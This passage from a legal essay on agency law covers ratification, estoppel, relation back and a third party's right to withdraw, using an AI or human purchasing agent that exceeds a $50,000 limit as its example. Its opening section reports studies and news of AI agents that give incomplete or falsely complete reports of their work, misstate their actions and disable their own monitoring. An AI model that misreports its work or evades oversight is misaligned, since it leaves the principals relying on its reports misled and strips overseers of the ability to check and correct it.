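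Even a full explanation from an AI agent may not match how it reached its decision. Desai and Riedl warn of this mismatch and doubt that such explanations should determine liability. They expect companies to need logs in case of litigation. They also propose explanations before the AI agent acts, which would help with prior approval. For ratification, the agent's reasons usually matter less than the act, since a principal can read a contract without knowing why the software signed it. A hidden commission is an important exception.

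Reports of the act itself are also unreliable:

- *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared AI agents' reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to only 9.4% of the actions. Much of this is harmless, since a complete report would be as long as the log. But reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where a developer later had to change or remove the AI agent's code, so a short report gives little indication of whether something went wrong.
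- In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), AI agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of the reports on those incomplete runs were misleading, because they either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The study calls the final report "not a reliable proxy for its execution". This is closer to what a principal should worry about, since an AI agent that approves a contract without reading one of its attachments may still report that it reviewed everything.
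- *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified failures that users had complained about, and 10.3% involved an AI agent misreporting its own actions. In one case it reported updating 15 files, and the user later found that one had not changed. These are shares of complaints, so they do not show how often AI agents misreport in ordinary use.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers OpenAI's October disclosure that an AI agent had falsely told a user it had not taken an action.

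If a court applies § 4.06 to an AI agent's contract, the company could be worse off with a bare notice than with a detailed but inaccurate report. A manager who approves the contract after reading "Contract signed. Cost $100,000" knows that the message omits the terms. A court could treat this like the uninspected chandelier and hold the company to the contract's terms, whatever they are. If a detailed report gives the wrong cancellation fee, the manager has no obvious reason to investigate, so the company has a better argument that the ratification does not bind it.

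*Kristensen* suggests that a company does not take the risk that an AI agent's report is wrong merely by approving a contract based on it, even if, as the vendor might argue, everyone knows these reports are unreliable. Click Media did not take the risk merely by knowing that its contractor was doing something that can be done unlawfully. A company that had already caught the same AI agent misreporting contracts would be in a weaker position.

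The company should not be treated as knowing everything in its own logs, though the vendor might also argue that it should. An agent always has the information about what it did, so if its records counted as the principal's knowledge, § 4.06 would protect no principal. The company would know what an entry said if a manager had opened the log and read it.

### What to find out before approving the $100,000 contract

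The manager should use the purchasing agent's summary only as a guide to where to look, whether the agent is an employee or an AI. The letter approving the contract should set out the main terms as the company understands them. The vendor can then object if it understands them differently, and if the letter omits an important term, the omission will help show that the company did not know about it.

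| Fact | Where to get it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Price and length | The signed contract and every document it refers to | Automatic renewal, price increases, charges on top of the $100,000 |
| The company's other obligations | The signed contract | Exclusivity, guarantees, promises to cover the vendor's losses |
| Cost of cancelling now | The contract for fees and notice periods, then the vendor | Work the vendor has already started, staff it has hired |
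| Who signed, for whom and when | The signature page and the log | The company's name, and the date from which the approval would take effect |
| What the agent told the vendor | Messages in the log, then the vendor's own account | False statements, promises about future orders |
| Side agreements | The vendor, in writing | Warranties or discounts that are not in the contract |
| What has already happened | The vendor and the company's payment records | Deposits, deliveries, access to the company's data |
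| Alternatives | Quotes and searches in the log, then the other suppliers | A cheaper offer for the same service, or one with easier cancellation |
| Benefits to the agent | The vendor, and the AI provider's terms if an AI agent signed | Commissions or payments to the employee or the provider |

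## Ratifying or repudiating by words, conduct or silence

A manager who has checked the $100,000 contract and likes it can tell the vendor that the company approves. This express ratification rarely causes trouble. Under § 4.01(2) of the Restatement, a principal also ratifies by conduct that justifies a reasonable assumption of consent, so a company can ratify a contract even if no one there thinks of what they are doing as approval.

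### Paying, using and keeping

In an example from UNIDROIT's *Chapter 2*, the agency rules in a model code for international contracts, an agent buys goods for more than the principal allowed him to pay. The principal receives the seller's bill, does not object and pays by bank transfer. The payment ratifies the purchase, even though the principal told neither the agent nor the seller, and the seller learns of the payment only later, from its bank.

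Keeping a benefit works in much the same way. DeMott explains that a principal can ratify an act that brought it nothing, but that keeping what the act produced is consistent with having consented to it. In her account, the principal can reply that it didn't know the specifics of what the agent did, or that it had a right to the benefit anyway.

The second reply narrowly succeeded in *BPX Operating Company v. Margaret Ann Strickhausen*, which the Supreme Court of Texas decided in 2021. Strickhausen had leased out her mineral rights on terms that forbade pooling without her "express written consent". Pooling means combining several tracts and sharing the royalties among their owners. BPX pooled her tract without that consent and then asked her to sign a ratification. Her lawyer objected in writing. BPX sent her a check for $249,901.73, calculated as if the pooling were valid, and she deposited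 it. She kept depositing monthly checks until they came to more than $700,000. The trial court ruled that she had ratified the pooling by taking the money.

The Supreme Court of Texas disagreed by five votes to four. It held that a party alleging implied ratification must point to words or actions that clearly show an intention to ratify. Strickhausen had objected repeatedly, and BPX owed her about 95% of the money even without the pooling. By BPX's own figures, her royalty was 25.03% if she agreed and 23.70% if she refused. The court left open whether she had ratified, and held only that BPX had not proved it conclusively enough to avoid a trial. The four dissenting justices thought that a party's conduct can count for more than her stated objections.

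The majority's view seems right on these facts, because BPX knew that Strickhausen objected and sent the checks anyway. But it would not help most buyers. The Supreme Court of Texas contrasted her with a landowner who would have received no royalties without pooling, and who ratified the pooling by accepting them. A company that complains about an unauthorized service contract while its staff use the service every day is closer to that landowner, because it has no right to the service apart from the contract.

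Courts differ over how clearly conduct must point to consent:

- In North Carolina, according to the UNC School of Government's *Agency* (2019), a course of conduct is evidence of ratification if it "reasonably tends to show" an intention to ratify.
- Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, the notes to a California jury instruction, quotes a decision under which the intention must be one that a court can fairly infer.
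- Texas wants clear evidence, as Strickhausen's case shows.
- South African law holds the principal only if an intention to ratify is the sole reasonable interpretation of the conduct. DeMott suggests that this may be the most protective rule among the countries she compares.

The South African test could change the result for the buyer who paid the over-limit bill. The buyer might show that a clerk pays every bill that arrives without comparing prices with the agent's instructions. If that reasonably explains the payment, intention to ratify is no longer the only reasonable explanation. The seller would have a better chance in North Carolina.

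### When silence counts

A principal does not agree to an unauthorized contract merely by learning of it and doing nothing. DeMott applies this even to a principal who knows all the material facts. Silence becomes consent only when the third party has reason to interpret it that way. In *Panamerican Operating, Inc. v. Maud Smith Estate*, a Texas court quoted the Restatement's general test, under which silence may count as consent when "a reasonable person would express dissent" to the inference others will draw from it.

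Past dealings are the clearest reason to expect a principal who objects to say so. If a purchasing agent has signed three over-limit contracts with a vendor, and the company objected to one within a week and let the others stand, the vendor can fairly take a month's silence about a fourth as approval. Longer silence is also stronger evidence of approval, since each week makes it harder to believe that the principal is still deciding. Courts find ratification by silence more readily when the principal's own agent has exceeded their authority than when a stranger has used the principal's name, since people do not normally have to answer for strangers.

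A contract normally requires each party to show assent, so it is not obvious why silence should ever bind anyone. Harris answers that the agent has already shown assent, and the only question is whether to attribute it to the principal. DeMott instead asks whether we can infer the principal's own consent from the circumstances. The two approaches usually give the same result, but they differ when a principal stays silent while plainly not wanting the contract.

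Estates Gazette's *Worboys v Carter and another* concerns Clifford Carter, a tenant farmer in the west of England who went to prison for VAT fraud in 1983, leaving a run-down farm and pressing creditors. A land agent named Clark visited him in prison and left with a signed form that let Clark deal with the landlord but not dispose of the tenancy. Clark misunderstood the form, and the next day he accepted an £80,000 offer for the tenancy from William Worboys.

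Carter came home to find Worboys's employees working the land. He did not want to leave, and he thought Clark should sort out the problem he had caused, so he said nothing to Worboys about Clark's lack of authority. When the Worboys family spent an evening at the farm and asked for a moving date, Carter replied that he would ring Clark. Worboys was due to auction his own farm the next day. By Carter's account, he advised Worboys not to sell, but he did not explain why, and Worboys sold. In January Carter made coffee while the family measured the house for their move.

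The trial judge held that Carter had ratified the contract and also that he was estopped from denying it. The Court of Appeal upheld the result on estoppel alone. Lord Justice Woolf doubted that a man could ratify a contract he clearly did not want. He saw ratification as mainly a matter between principal and agent, and Carter had made his reluctance plain to Clark. But Carter could see that Worboys believed he had a binding contract and was selling his farm because of it. Under an earlier English decision, *Spiro v Lintern*, anyone who sees another person acting to their detriment on such a mistaken belief has a duty to correct it, so Carter had to give up the tenancy.

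An American court might have been readier to find ratification, because the test in § 4.01 of the Restatement is how conduct appears to others. But it could just as easily have used estoppel, under § 4.08. Estoppel is the greater danger for a principal who hopes that an unwanted contract will go away, because silence while the third party commits itself can be enough, even if the principal never decided to accept the contract.

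### How an inattentive company could be bound

Suppose the vendor bills the $100,000 contract in ten monthly installments of $10,000. The company's payment software matches each invoice to a signed contract and pays it. Each installment is far below $50,000, so nobody reviews it. Staff like the service and use it daily. After six months, the finance director notices the contract. By then the company has paid $60,000, more than the purchasing agent had authority to spend.

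Nobody decided to accept this contract, but the vendor can point to six payments without protest and half a year of use, much more than the single bank transfer in UNIDROIT's example. The company's best reply is that ratification requires knowledge of the material facts, and nobody with power to approve the contract knew of it. In a federal court that uses the Ninth Circuit's model instruction, the company can also argue that automatic payment is not the conscious decision the instruction requires.

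The reply no longer works once the finance director has read the contract. If the company then makes the seventh payment and its staff keep using the service, it does so knowing about the contract, and the argument for ratification becomes strong. The reply is also weaker if earlier warning signs should have prompted someone to look, such as an invoice marked "6 of 10, contract total $100,000" that a manager initialed.

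A principal's ignorance is also a weaker defense against arguments other than ratification. In the D.C. Circuit's *DBI Architects, P.C. v. American Express Travel–Related Services Co., Inc.* (2004), an accounting manager had herself added to her firm's credit card account without the firm's knowledge. Over about ten months she charged $133,254.79 for clothing, travel, jewelry and other personal items. American Express sent ten monthly statements listing her as a cardholder, but she received them herself and paid them with the firm's checks.

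A lower court had held that the firm gave her apparent authority by failing to read the statements. The appeal court rejected that reasoning, because silence without payment is equally consistent with never having received a statement. But it held that by repeatedly paying itemized bills, the firm had led American Express to reasonably believe she could use the card. It left the lower court to work out how many payments that took. It said the firm's trouble came from letting one person both approve bills and pay them. A company makes the same mistake if it lets one AI agent both sign contracts and approve the invoices for them.

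In the Third Circuit's *Francis Azur v. Chase Bank USA NA* (2010), the principal, Azur, did not even know that he had a Chase card. His personal assistant drew cash on it, usually twice a day, and took more than $1 million over seven years. She paid the bills from his bank account, and at least 65 statements showed the charges. The court held that she had apparent authority and that he could not recover the money.

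These decisions would not automatically bind the company to the $100,000 contract. Each card charge was a new transaction, so payment of the old charges could explain why the bank trusted the later ones. The vendor signed before the company had paid anything, so later payments cannot explain why it trusted the purchasing agent that day, though they could explain why it accepted the same agent's signature on a renewal. For the original contract, the vendor would need estoppel and some loss suffered in reliance, such as turning away another customer.

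The D.C. Circuit also set aside the case of a cardholder whose bank pays each bill automatically without the cardholder having notice of the charges. That only partly helps the company, because it did receive the vendor's invoices. The card cases also arose under a federal statute that puts most of the risk of fraud on card issuers. A company buying services from a vendor has no such protection.

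### The whole contract or none of it

Under the American rule in § 4.07, a ratification must cover the whole of a single transaction, so the company cannot approve only the first $50,000 worth of the contract. UNIDROIT treats partial approval as a proposal to change the contract, which the third party, here the vendor, may refuse. If the vendor agrees, the two have a new, smaller contract. If the company keeps using the service while it waits for an answer, its offer may give it very little protection.

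The rule also applies to a principal who keeps the money but rejects the terms on which it was obtained. In a 1980 case that the Supreme Court of Texas cited, an agent had agreed without authority that another creditor's claim would rank ahead of his principal's. The principal ratified the agreement by keeping a down payment that it would not have received otherwise. A principal also cannot approve a contract and reject the false statements the agent used to obtain it.

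Ratifying one act does not require ratifying an entirely different one, according to notes published by the UNC School of Government. If the purchasing agent also signed a software license with the same vendor, the company can accept the service contract and refuse the license, unless the two were really one bargain.

According to DeMott, Dutch law has an exception under which a third party may have to accept partial ratification when that fits its duty to limit its own losses. A Dutch vendor might then have to perform $50,000 worth of services for the company and claim the rest of its loss from the agent. The vendor bears the risk that the agent cannot pay, so the exception is harsh on a vendor who dealt with an employee of modest means, and harsher if the agent was software.

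### Form and notice

Ratification usually needs no particular form, except when the law requires one for the agent's original authority. Chest of Books' *Authorization By Ratification*, from an old American textbook, gives the example of states that require written authority to sell land, where a principal must also ratify a sale in writing. The textbook adds that a principal who has taken the benefits may be estopped from relying on the missing formality. The American Law Institute's § 3.02 has a similar exception for a third party who changed position because it reasonably believed the agent had authority.

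Parties can require express written approval in their contracts. Strickhausen's clause requiring "express written consent" still allowed implied ratification, but it made the court much more reluctant to find it. A company could state in its purchase terms that only a letter signed by the finance director can approve a contract above $50,000. Its staff would have to follow the rule, because a court may find that a company that routinely ignores such a clause has waived it.

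Countries also disagree on whether the principal must tell anybody. DeMott reports these rules:

| Law | Must the principal communicate the ratification? |
|---|---|
| United States, England, France, UNIDROIT | No |
| Germany, South Africa | Yes, to the agent or the third party |
| Netherlands | Yes, to the third party |

Requiring notice looks fairer to the third party, which otherwise may not know whether it has a contract, but DeMott sees a drawback. Suppose the board minutes record approval of the $100,000 contract, but nobody notifies the vendor. If the price of such services then falls, a company in a country that requires notice could argue that its approval never took effect, giving itself a second chance to decide. Under the American rule, the vendor could use the minutes to prove ratification.

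An American manager should therefore be careful with internal messages. An email to the purchasing agent that reads "over your limit, but fine, keep them" could ratify the contract even if the vendor never sees it. Under UNIDROIT's rules, the company cannot take the ratification back once the vendor knows of it.

### Refusing the contract

Before refusing, the company should check whether apparent authority already binds it. If it does, a letter refusing to perform is a breach of contract, and the company should negotiate a way out instead. Otherwise it should do the following, preferably on the same day:

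1. Stop using the service, and cancel the automatic payments. Staff need to know, or somebody will log in the next morning.
2. Return whatever the company still has, such as equipment, data or a discount paid in cash. It cannot return services that it has already used, and may have to pay their reasonable value. The payment should carry a note that it covers past work and does not approve the contract.
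3. Tell the vendor directly that the agent had no authority and that the company will not be bound. Carter complained to his own agent and lost. Telling the vendor that the company "has concerns" is not much better.
4. Record who discovered the contract, when, what they knew and why the company refused it. Strickhausen's file contained no letters between March 2013 and August 2014 apart from the delivery of checks, so for those seventeen months she had to rely on her lawyer's sworn statement that he had kept objecting.

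The letter can be short: "On March 3 our purchasing agent signed a $100,000 service contract with you. The agent's limit was $50,000, and we learned of the contract today. We do not approve it and will not be bound by it. We have stopped using the service. Please send us an account of the work done so far and tell us where to return your equipment."

After sending it, the company should not ask for a later delivery date or complain that a report is late. Both imply that there is a contract to perform.

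## Retroactive effect and the third party's right to withdraw

Suppose the purchasing agent signed the $100,000 service contract on March 3 and the manager writes to approve it on March 20. The company and the vendor then have a contract that dates from March 3, because a ratified act counts as authorized from the moment the agent did it. This rule is called relation back. It usually only makes the law match what everyone already assumed. The vendor thought it had a contract when it started work and sent an invoice, and the approval gives those actions a legal basis.

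Relation back causes trouble when something changes between the act and the approval, especially if the third party changes its mind. Suppose the vendor writes on March 10 that it no longer wants the contract. The company had not yet agreed to anything, so the vendor seems free to withdraw. But if the company approves on March 20, relation back would date the contract to a week before the vendor's letter. English and American law give opposite answers on whether the vendor is bound, and the English rule comes from a dispute about a lease.

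### Lambert's lease

On December 8, 1886, Lambert wrote to Scratchley, a director of Bolton Partners, offering to lease some of the company's property. Scratchley showed the offer to the company's works committee, which approved it although it had no power to bind the company. On December 14, Scratchley accepted in the company's name. The company's solicitor then sent Lambert a draft agreement with terms he had never offered, and he objected. On January 13, 1887, Lambert withdrew his offer, complaining of misrepresentation. The company sued to make him take the lease. Its board confirmed Scratchley's acceptance only later that month, after the lawsuit had begun.

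The trial judge found no misrepresentation and ordered Lambert to go through with the lease. The Court of Appeal agreed in 1889. According to *The Rule in Bolton v. Lambert*, the court started from the maxim that ratification is equivalent to prior authority. If Scratchley had had authority on December 14, his letter would have completed a contract that day, and Lambert could not have withdrawn a month later. The board's ratification had the same effect. Lord Justice Cotton wrote that the authority "was thrown back to the time when the act was done by Scratchley".

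Two of the judges thought that Lambert already had a contract on the day he withdrew, "subject to" proof that Scratchley had authority. Lord Justice Lindley could find nothing in the books that let a man withdraw an offer which the principal had accepted "through an agent or otherwise". But the dispute was about whether the principal had accepted it. On January 13 only a director and a committee had accepted, and neither had the power to.

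### Bound on one side only

Edward Fry, an appeal judge, criticized the decision in his treatise on specific performance, the kind of court order the company had won. He pointed out that a mere stranger could now stop someone from withdrawing an offer until its intended recipient had decided whether to ratify. In the meantime, the person who made the offer would have neither a contract nor the right to withdraw the offer.

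In 1890 Mr. Justice North had to apply the rule to applicants for shares in a copper-mining company. Two directors had issued the shares without the quorum the company's rules required, and a proper meeting confirmed the issue about twelve weeks later. By then one applicant, Badman, had stopped his check and asked the company to release him. Another, Bosanquet, had paid an installment under protest. North thought both had withdrawn before the company ratified, but he could not distinguish their cases from Lambert's, so he held them to their shares while objecting to the result. Anyone who dealt with an unauthorized agent, he wrote, would be less able to withdraw than someone who made the same offer directly to the principal. The agent's acceptance would bind him but not the principal.

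North's comparison is hard to rebut. If Lambert had sent his offer straight to the board, he could have withdrawn it at any time before the board accepted. He lost that freedom because someone without authority had already accepted the offer.

The American writer Wambaugh suggested an explanation of ratification that avoids this result. He treated the third party's consent as continuing until the third party withdraws it. On that view, the principal's late approval works because the third party still consents, and nobody needs to pretend that the agent had authority all along. Once the third party had withdrawn, the principal would have no consent left to accept and so could not ratify.

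Justice Isaacs attacked the English rule at greater length in a dissent in the High Court of Australia's *Davison v Vickery's Motors Limited* (1925). On a Saturday in January 1924, Davison agreed with Vickery, a director, to sell Vickery's company a car for £250 and to spend the money on its shares. Vickery had no power to issue shares by himself. Davison's mother, who turned out to own the car, refused to sell it, so on Monday morning Davison hurried to Vickery to call everything off. Shortly before he arrived, at about 9:15, Vickery and the company's secretary, who was standing in for another director, had held a directors' meeting in Vickery's hotel bedroom and approved the shares.

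Three of the five judges refused to consider whether Vickery had authority, because Davison's lawyers had not raised the point at the trial. Isaacs did consider it, and concluded that the decision against Lambert was not good law. He mainly objected to the idea of a contract that binds one side while the other decides: "You cannot have a contract which at the same time is no contract." He accepted relation back as a legal fiction, but thought courts should not apply a fiction where it would cause harm, because legal fictions exist to prevent harm. He also pointed to *Mayor of Kidderminster v. Hardwick*, an English decision of 1873 that had gone the other way and that nobody had cited in Lambert's case. He thought an Australian court should at least examine the English decision against Lambert before following it.

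### The case for holding Lambert to his offer

The best defence of the English rule is that Lambert got the bargain he sought. He offered to take a lease on certain terms and received a letter accepting them. He later tried to withdraw because of an alleged misrepresentation, which the court found had not occurred, and not because Scratchley lacked authority. If Scratchley had had the authority he claimed, Lambert would still have lost, and few people would have thought it unfair. The missing authority made no difference to what Lambert wanted or expected, so letting him rely on it would have given him a way out that he had not bargained for.

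This argument is persuasive if the principal ratifies. But Lambert wanted a lease that would bind the company as well. Between mid-December and late January, the company could have let the property to someone else at a higher rent and told him, correctly, that he had no lease. A third party that gets the contract only if the principal still wants it has received less than it bargained for. How much less depends on the value of the principal's freedom to decline, which can be calculated.

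### What the principal's option is worth

DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option that the principal can use after seeing how the market has moved. Suppose an agent buys 1,000 units of a commodity in the principal's name but without authority, at the market price of $100 each. Two weeks later, the price is equally likely to be $120 or $80.

If the agent had been authorized, the principal would gain $20,000 in one case and lose $20,000 in the other, breaking even on average. If the agent had no authority, the principal can see the market price before deciding whether to ratify. At $120 it ratifies and gets goods worth $120,000 for $100,000. At $80 it repudiates the purchase and buys more cheaply elsewhere. It gains $20,000 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of $10,000. The seller either hands over $120,000 worth of goods for $100,000 or keeps goods it thought it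 had sold, which are now worth only $80,000.

The table compares each party's position with having made no contract and trading at the market price after two weeks.

| | Price is $120 | Price is $80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized purchase: principal | +$20,000 | −$20,000 | $0 |
| Authorized purchase: seller | −$20,000 | +$20,000 | $0 |
| Unauthorized purchase: principal | +$20,000 | $0 | +$10,000 |
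| Unauthorized purchase: seller | −$20,000 | $0 | −$10,000 |

The principal's whole gain comes from the seller, and the principal can get it without skill or planning, just by waiting.

In a similar English case of 1899, Vilmar sold 3,000 quarters of wheat in a principal's name. He meant to keep the profit, and used the name because the buyers would not deal with him personally for financial reasons. After the market fell, the buyers, who suspected what he had done, refused to complete the purchase. The principal then ratified the sale at Vilmar's request. The court followed the decision against Lambert and held the buyers to the old price. If wheat had risen instead, the principal would have had no reason to ratify, and the buyers could not have made the principal deliver at the old price.

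The option is worth more when prices move more. If the price might be $150 or $50, the same purchase would give the principal an average gain of $25,000. If it might be $101 or $99, the gain would be $500. Prices for business services seldom jump in two weeks, so the option probably has modest value for the company considering the $100,000 contract. The company mainly gains time to look for a better offer.

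### When the agent has to pay

Besides its claim against the principal, the seller may have one against the agent. Under Article 2.2.6 of UNIDROIT's *Authority of Agents*, an agent who acted without authority must pay the third party enough to put it where it would have been if the agent had been authorized, including the profit it would have made. In UNIDROIT's example, an agent sells a cargo of oil without authority and the owner refuses to ratify. The buyer can recover from the agent the difference between the contract price and the market price.

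In the commodity example, if the price fell to $80 and the principal repudiated, the seller would claim $20 a unit from the agent and have goods worth $80,000 plus a payment of $20,000. If the price rose to $120 and the principal ratified, the seller would receive the contract price of $100,000. The seller ends up with $100,000 either way, as it would have if the agent had been authorized.

The agent now carries the risk. It owes nothing at $120 and $20,000 at $80, so it loses $10,000 on average. The principal still gains $10,000 on average, so the agent's liability changes who bears the loss without reducing the value of the principal's option.

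This improves the case for the English rule considerably, because a third party who can collect from the agent gets the bargain it sought whether or not the principal ratifies. But UNIDROIT denies the claim to anyone who knew, or ought to have known, that the agent lacked authority. In its example, a construction company that agreed with a junior employee to redecorate his employer's premises cannot claim from him, because it should have realized that someone of his rank could not order the work. The claim is also worth only what the agent can pay. If the agent in the commodity example has $5,000, the seller's average loss falls only from $10,000 to $7,500.

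An AI agent has no money to pay with. If a court treated it like an employee who had exceeded their authority, and held nobody else liable, the seller would lose an average of $10,000 to the company using the software. The company would have little reason to correct an AI agent that kept exceeding its limits with new sellers, because each unauthorized purchase would give it another free option to ratify.

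Courts could make the provider pay by treating it as the false agent. It would then lose $10,000 on an average purchase of this kind and would presumably raise its fees to cover the loss, so the company would end up paying for its own option. But the provider would not be liable if the seller should have known of the AI agent's limits, and a seller that knows it is dealing with software may have trouble showing that it had no reason to ask about them.

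Attributing the purchase to the company would remove the option, because the company would be bound at $80 as well as at $120. If courts instead let companies repudiate what their AI agents sign, sellers will need some other protection, most obviously a right to withdraw before the company decides whether to ratify.

### Withdrawing before the principal decides

In the United States, the third party can withdraw before the principal ratifies. Under § 4.05(1) of the Restatement, ratification has no effect once the third party has shown that it intends to withdraw. A seller that discovers the missing authority on the first day can cancel while the price is still $100, and the principal loses its option. A seller that finds out later can still cancel when the price is $120, if the principal has not yet ratified. According to DeMott, it seems not to matter whether the seller knew from the beginning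 that the agent lacked authority.

The right is less useful than it looks, because most third parties think they already have a binding contract and see no reason to withdraw. A seller who never learns about the agent's limit will deliver at $120 and be told, after the price has fallen to $80, that there was no sale. The right can also help people by accident. Under the American rule, Lambert would have escaped the lease because the agent lacked authority, though he had not complained about that. Withdrawal also doesn't help if apparent authority already binds both sides, since American principals can rely on apparent authority too.

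A right to withdraw can even give the option to the seller instead of the principal. Suppose the seller discovers the problem first and the agent can pay. At $120 the seller withdraws and sells to someone else. At $80 it waits for the principal to repudiate and claims $20,000 from the agent. The seller now gains $10,000 on average, and the agent again pays for all of it. DeMott accepts that third parties may speculate like this, but expects that they will usually have less opportunity than principals because they must act before the principal ratifies.

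The third party may not know when the principal has ratified. American law does not require the principal to tell anyone, so under that law Davison could have lost because of a meeting in a hotel bedroom that he knew nothing about, as long as the directors had the power to ratify. DeMott points out that a principal might approve a contract in a way that the third party could never prove, then wait to see whether the terms stayed attractive. A principal that wants to keep a contract should send the vendor a dated letter the same day it decides. Until the vendor has the letter, a dispute about whether ratification or withdrawal came first will depend on the principal's own records, and a court may be suspicious of them.

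Under Article 2.2.9(3) of the UNIDROIT Principles, a third party who neither knew nor ought to have known that the agent lacked authority can refuse to be bound by notifying the principal at any time before ratification. According to the official comment, the purpose is to prevent the principal from being the only one who can speculate on the market. A third party who knew cannot withdraw, which seems reasonable, since it made the deal knowing the principal might not approve.

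### Making the principal decide

Under German law, a third party that wants the contract but does not know whether it has one can demand an answer from the principal. If the principal does not reply within two weeks, the law treats this as a refusal, and any later ratification has no effect.

This shortens the option without removing it. In the commodity example, a seller that sent its demand on the day of the purchase would give the principal two weeks to answer, just long enough to see whether the price went to $120 or $80, so the option would still be worth $10,000. The demand protects the seller only from later price changes. German law also lets a third party withdraw if it did not know that the agent lacked authority, which is the better choice for a seller worried about the price.

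Dutch law and Article 2.2.9(2) of UNIDROIT's rules let the third party set a reasonable period, whereas German law fixes one. For goods whose price changes every hour, a day might be reasonable, so the principal would have much less to gain by waiting than under German law. UNIDROIT also requires a principal that ratifies after the third party sets a period to notify the third party, so that the principal cannot ratify in secret.

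An earlier version of the Principles of European Contract Law, a model code, treated silence after a demand as approval, and a later version reversed this. The earlier rule would have stopped principals from keeping the option open by doing nothing, but it would also have bound a principal who had overlooked a letter. DeMott compares the demand to a rule in American sales law under which a party with reasonable grounds to doubt the other side may demand assurance that it will perform and, if commercially reasonable, suspend its own performance in the meantime.

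Under Dutch law, a third party's withdrawal is either ineffective or contrary to good faith if its only purpose is to get a better deal elsewhere. So a Dutch seller cannot cancel at $120 in order to sell to someone else. The rule stops the seller from speculating in this way, but the principal keeps the option to ratify solely because of the price.

That imbalance is tolerable if the agent can pay, because the seller gets $100 a unit either way. It is hard to defend if the agent is software, because the seller would bear the loss when the price fell and could not withdraw when it rose. The rule may also be easy to evade, since a seller that wants $120 can say it no longer trusts the agent, and the principal would have to show that this was not the real reason.

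The outcome for the $100,000 contract could depend on which law applies. Suppose the vendor did not know about the purchasing agent's limit, and no apparent authority binds the company. On March 10 the vendor finds a customer who will pay more and tells the company it is withdrawing. The company approves the contract on March 20.

| Law | Can the company hold the vendor to the contract? | What the rule leaves of the principal's option |
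|---|---|---|
| England | Yes, if it ratified within a reasonable time | Nearly all of it |
| United States | No | Nothing once the third party withdraws |
| UNIDROIT | No, because the vendor did not know of the limit | The option against a third party who knew, until a deadline that party sets |
| Germany | No, for the same reason | The option against a third party who knew, until two weeks after a demand |
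| Netherlands | Probably, because the vendor left only for a better price | The option until a reasonable deadline set by the third party |

The American rule protects the third party most clearly against the principal's option to ratify or not, and the UNIDROIT rule is the fairest of the five. The UNIDROIT rule lets a third party who was misled about the agent's authority withdraw and binds one who knowingly took a chance, but both can insist on an answer from the principal.

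### Whether English courts have narrowed the rule

English judges soon became uneasy about the decision against Lambert. In 1900 Lindley himself, speaking for the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for the British colonies, remarked that it "presents difficulties" and reserved the right to reconsider it. In a 1924 Privy Council appeal, Viscount Cave called it a startling decision. Cardozo, then a judge of New York's highest court, wrote in 1915 that it was inconsistent with many American cases.

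English courts have nevertheless made exceptions to the decision instead of overruling it. One comes from *Walter v. James* (1871), where a court let an agent and a third party agree to undo a payment before the principal had approved it. The judges in Lambert's case accepted that this applied to contracts too, so Lambert could have withdrawn if Scratchley had agreed to cancel. *The Rule in Bolton v. Lambert* finds this exception easier to explain in theory than a right to withdraw without the agent's agreement, but asks why, if practical reasons justified the exception, they did not also justify that right. An agent who fears having to pay damages may be glad to cancel.

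The third party can also withdraw if the contract requires a particular form and the principal has not yet ratified in that form. In 1892 a tenant of the city of Oxford offered to give up his lease and put up a new building in return for a 75-year lease. The contract needed the city's seal, so the tenant could withdraw until the city had ratified under seal. English courts also require the principal to ratify within a reasonable time. They let the third party withdraw when the agent accepted expressly subject to the principal's approval.

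The requirement that a principal ratify within a reasonable time could have defeated the rule, because a third party could always withdraw if objecting were enough to end that time. The Court of Appeal did not go that far with the copper-mine shares. It upheld the ratification partly because it thought neither applicant had repudiated the purchase, and Lindley dismissed Bosanquet's letter as "a growl". The 1941 article suggests that a court might give heavy weight to a third party's specific objection that the agent had no authority, which Lambert never raised.

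More recent decisions restrict relation back without giving the third party a general right to withdraw:

- In *Smith v Henniker-Major and Co* (2002), a judgment in the Court of Appeal treated the loss of a right that someone already had as an example of a wider limit on ratification, unfair prejudice.
- An employment appeal case summarized in Old Square Chambers' *Nottinghamshire Healthcare NHS v Prison Officers Association ors* confirmed that ratification has retrospective effect, with exceptions such as acts that are valid only if done by a certain time.
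- According to WLR Daily's *Adams and others v Ford and others* (2012), the Court of Appeal still considered itself bound by a 1994 authority that lets a claimant ratify a lawsuit which a solicitor started in the claimant's name without permission.

In 2009, DeMott still described English law as giving the third party no right to withdraw on its own. The reference to unfair prejudice is the best basis for challenging this rule. A seller could fairly claim such prejudice if, after it had withdrawn, it was held to a price of $100 by a principal that would have refused to ratify had the price fallen to $80. But the argument would be stronger if the seller had no solvent agent to sue, and it would still have to overcome the decision against Lambert.

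Until a higher court takes up that argument, a third party under English law that discovers the agent lacked authority should first ask the agent to agree in writing to cancel, rather than argue about something else as Lambert did. If the agent refuses, the third party should write to the principal that the agent had no authority, that it does not consider itself bound, and that it is about to deal with someone else. A principal that receives this letter and wants the contract should ratify immediately, because each day of delay makes its approval look more like a decision about the price.

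## Deadlines and the rights of outsiders

Even if the vendor never tries to withdraw, the company cannot wait a year and approve the $100,000 contract once prices have risen. English courts expect a principal to ratify within a reasonable time, and in both English and American law a fixed deadline or a drastic change in circumstances can end the power to ratify sooner. Even a timely ratification cannot take away rights that an outsider to the contract has gained in the meantime.

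### A reasonable time

In September 1888 the Metropolitan Asylum Board, which ran hospitals for London's poor, advertised for food supplies. On September 18 Kingham and Sons offered to supply eggs at a set price from September 30 until the following March. The board decided on September 22 to accept, and its clerk wrote to the firm. But the acceptance lacked the board's seal, so it did not bind the board. Two days later the firm withdrew because it had made a mistake about the price. The board ratified the acceptance under seal on October 6 and sued for breach of contract.

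The board relied on the recent decision that had held Lambert to his offer even though he had withdrawn it. Lord Justice Fry, who criticized that decision in his treatise, avoided its result. According to *The Rule in Bolton v. Lambert*, he held that a ratification binds the third party only if it comes within a reasonable time after the unauthorized acceptance, and that this time can never extend past the day the contract is to begin. The eggs were due from September 30, so the board ratified six days too late.

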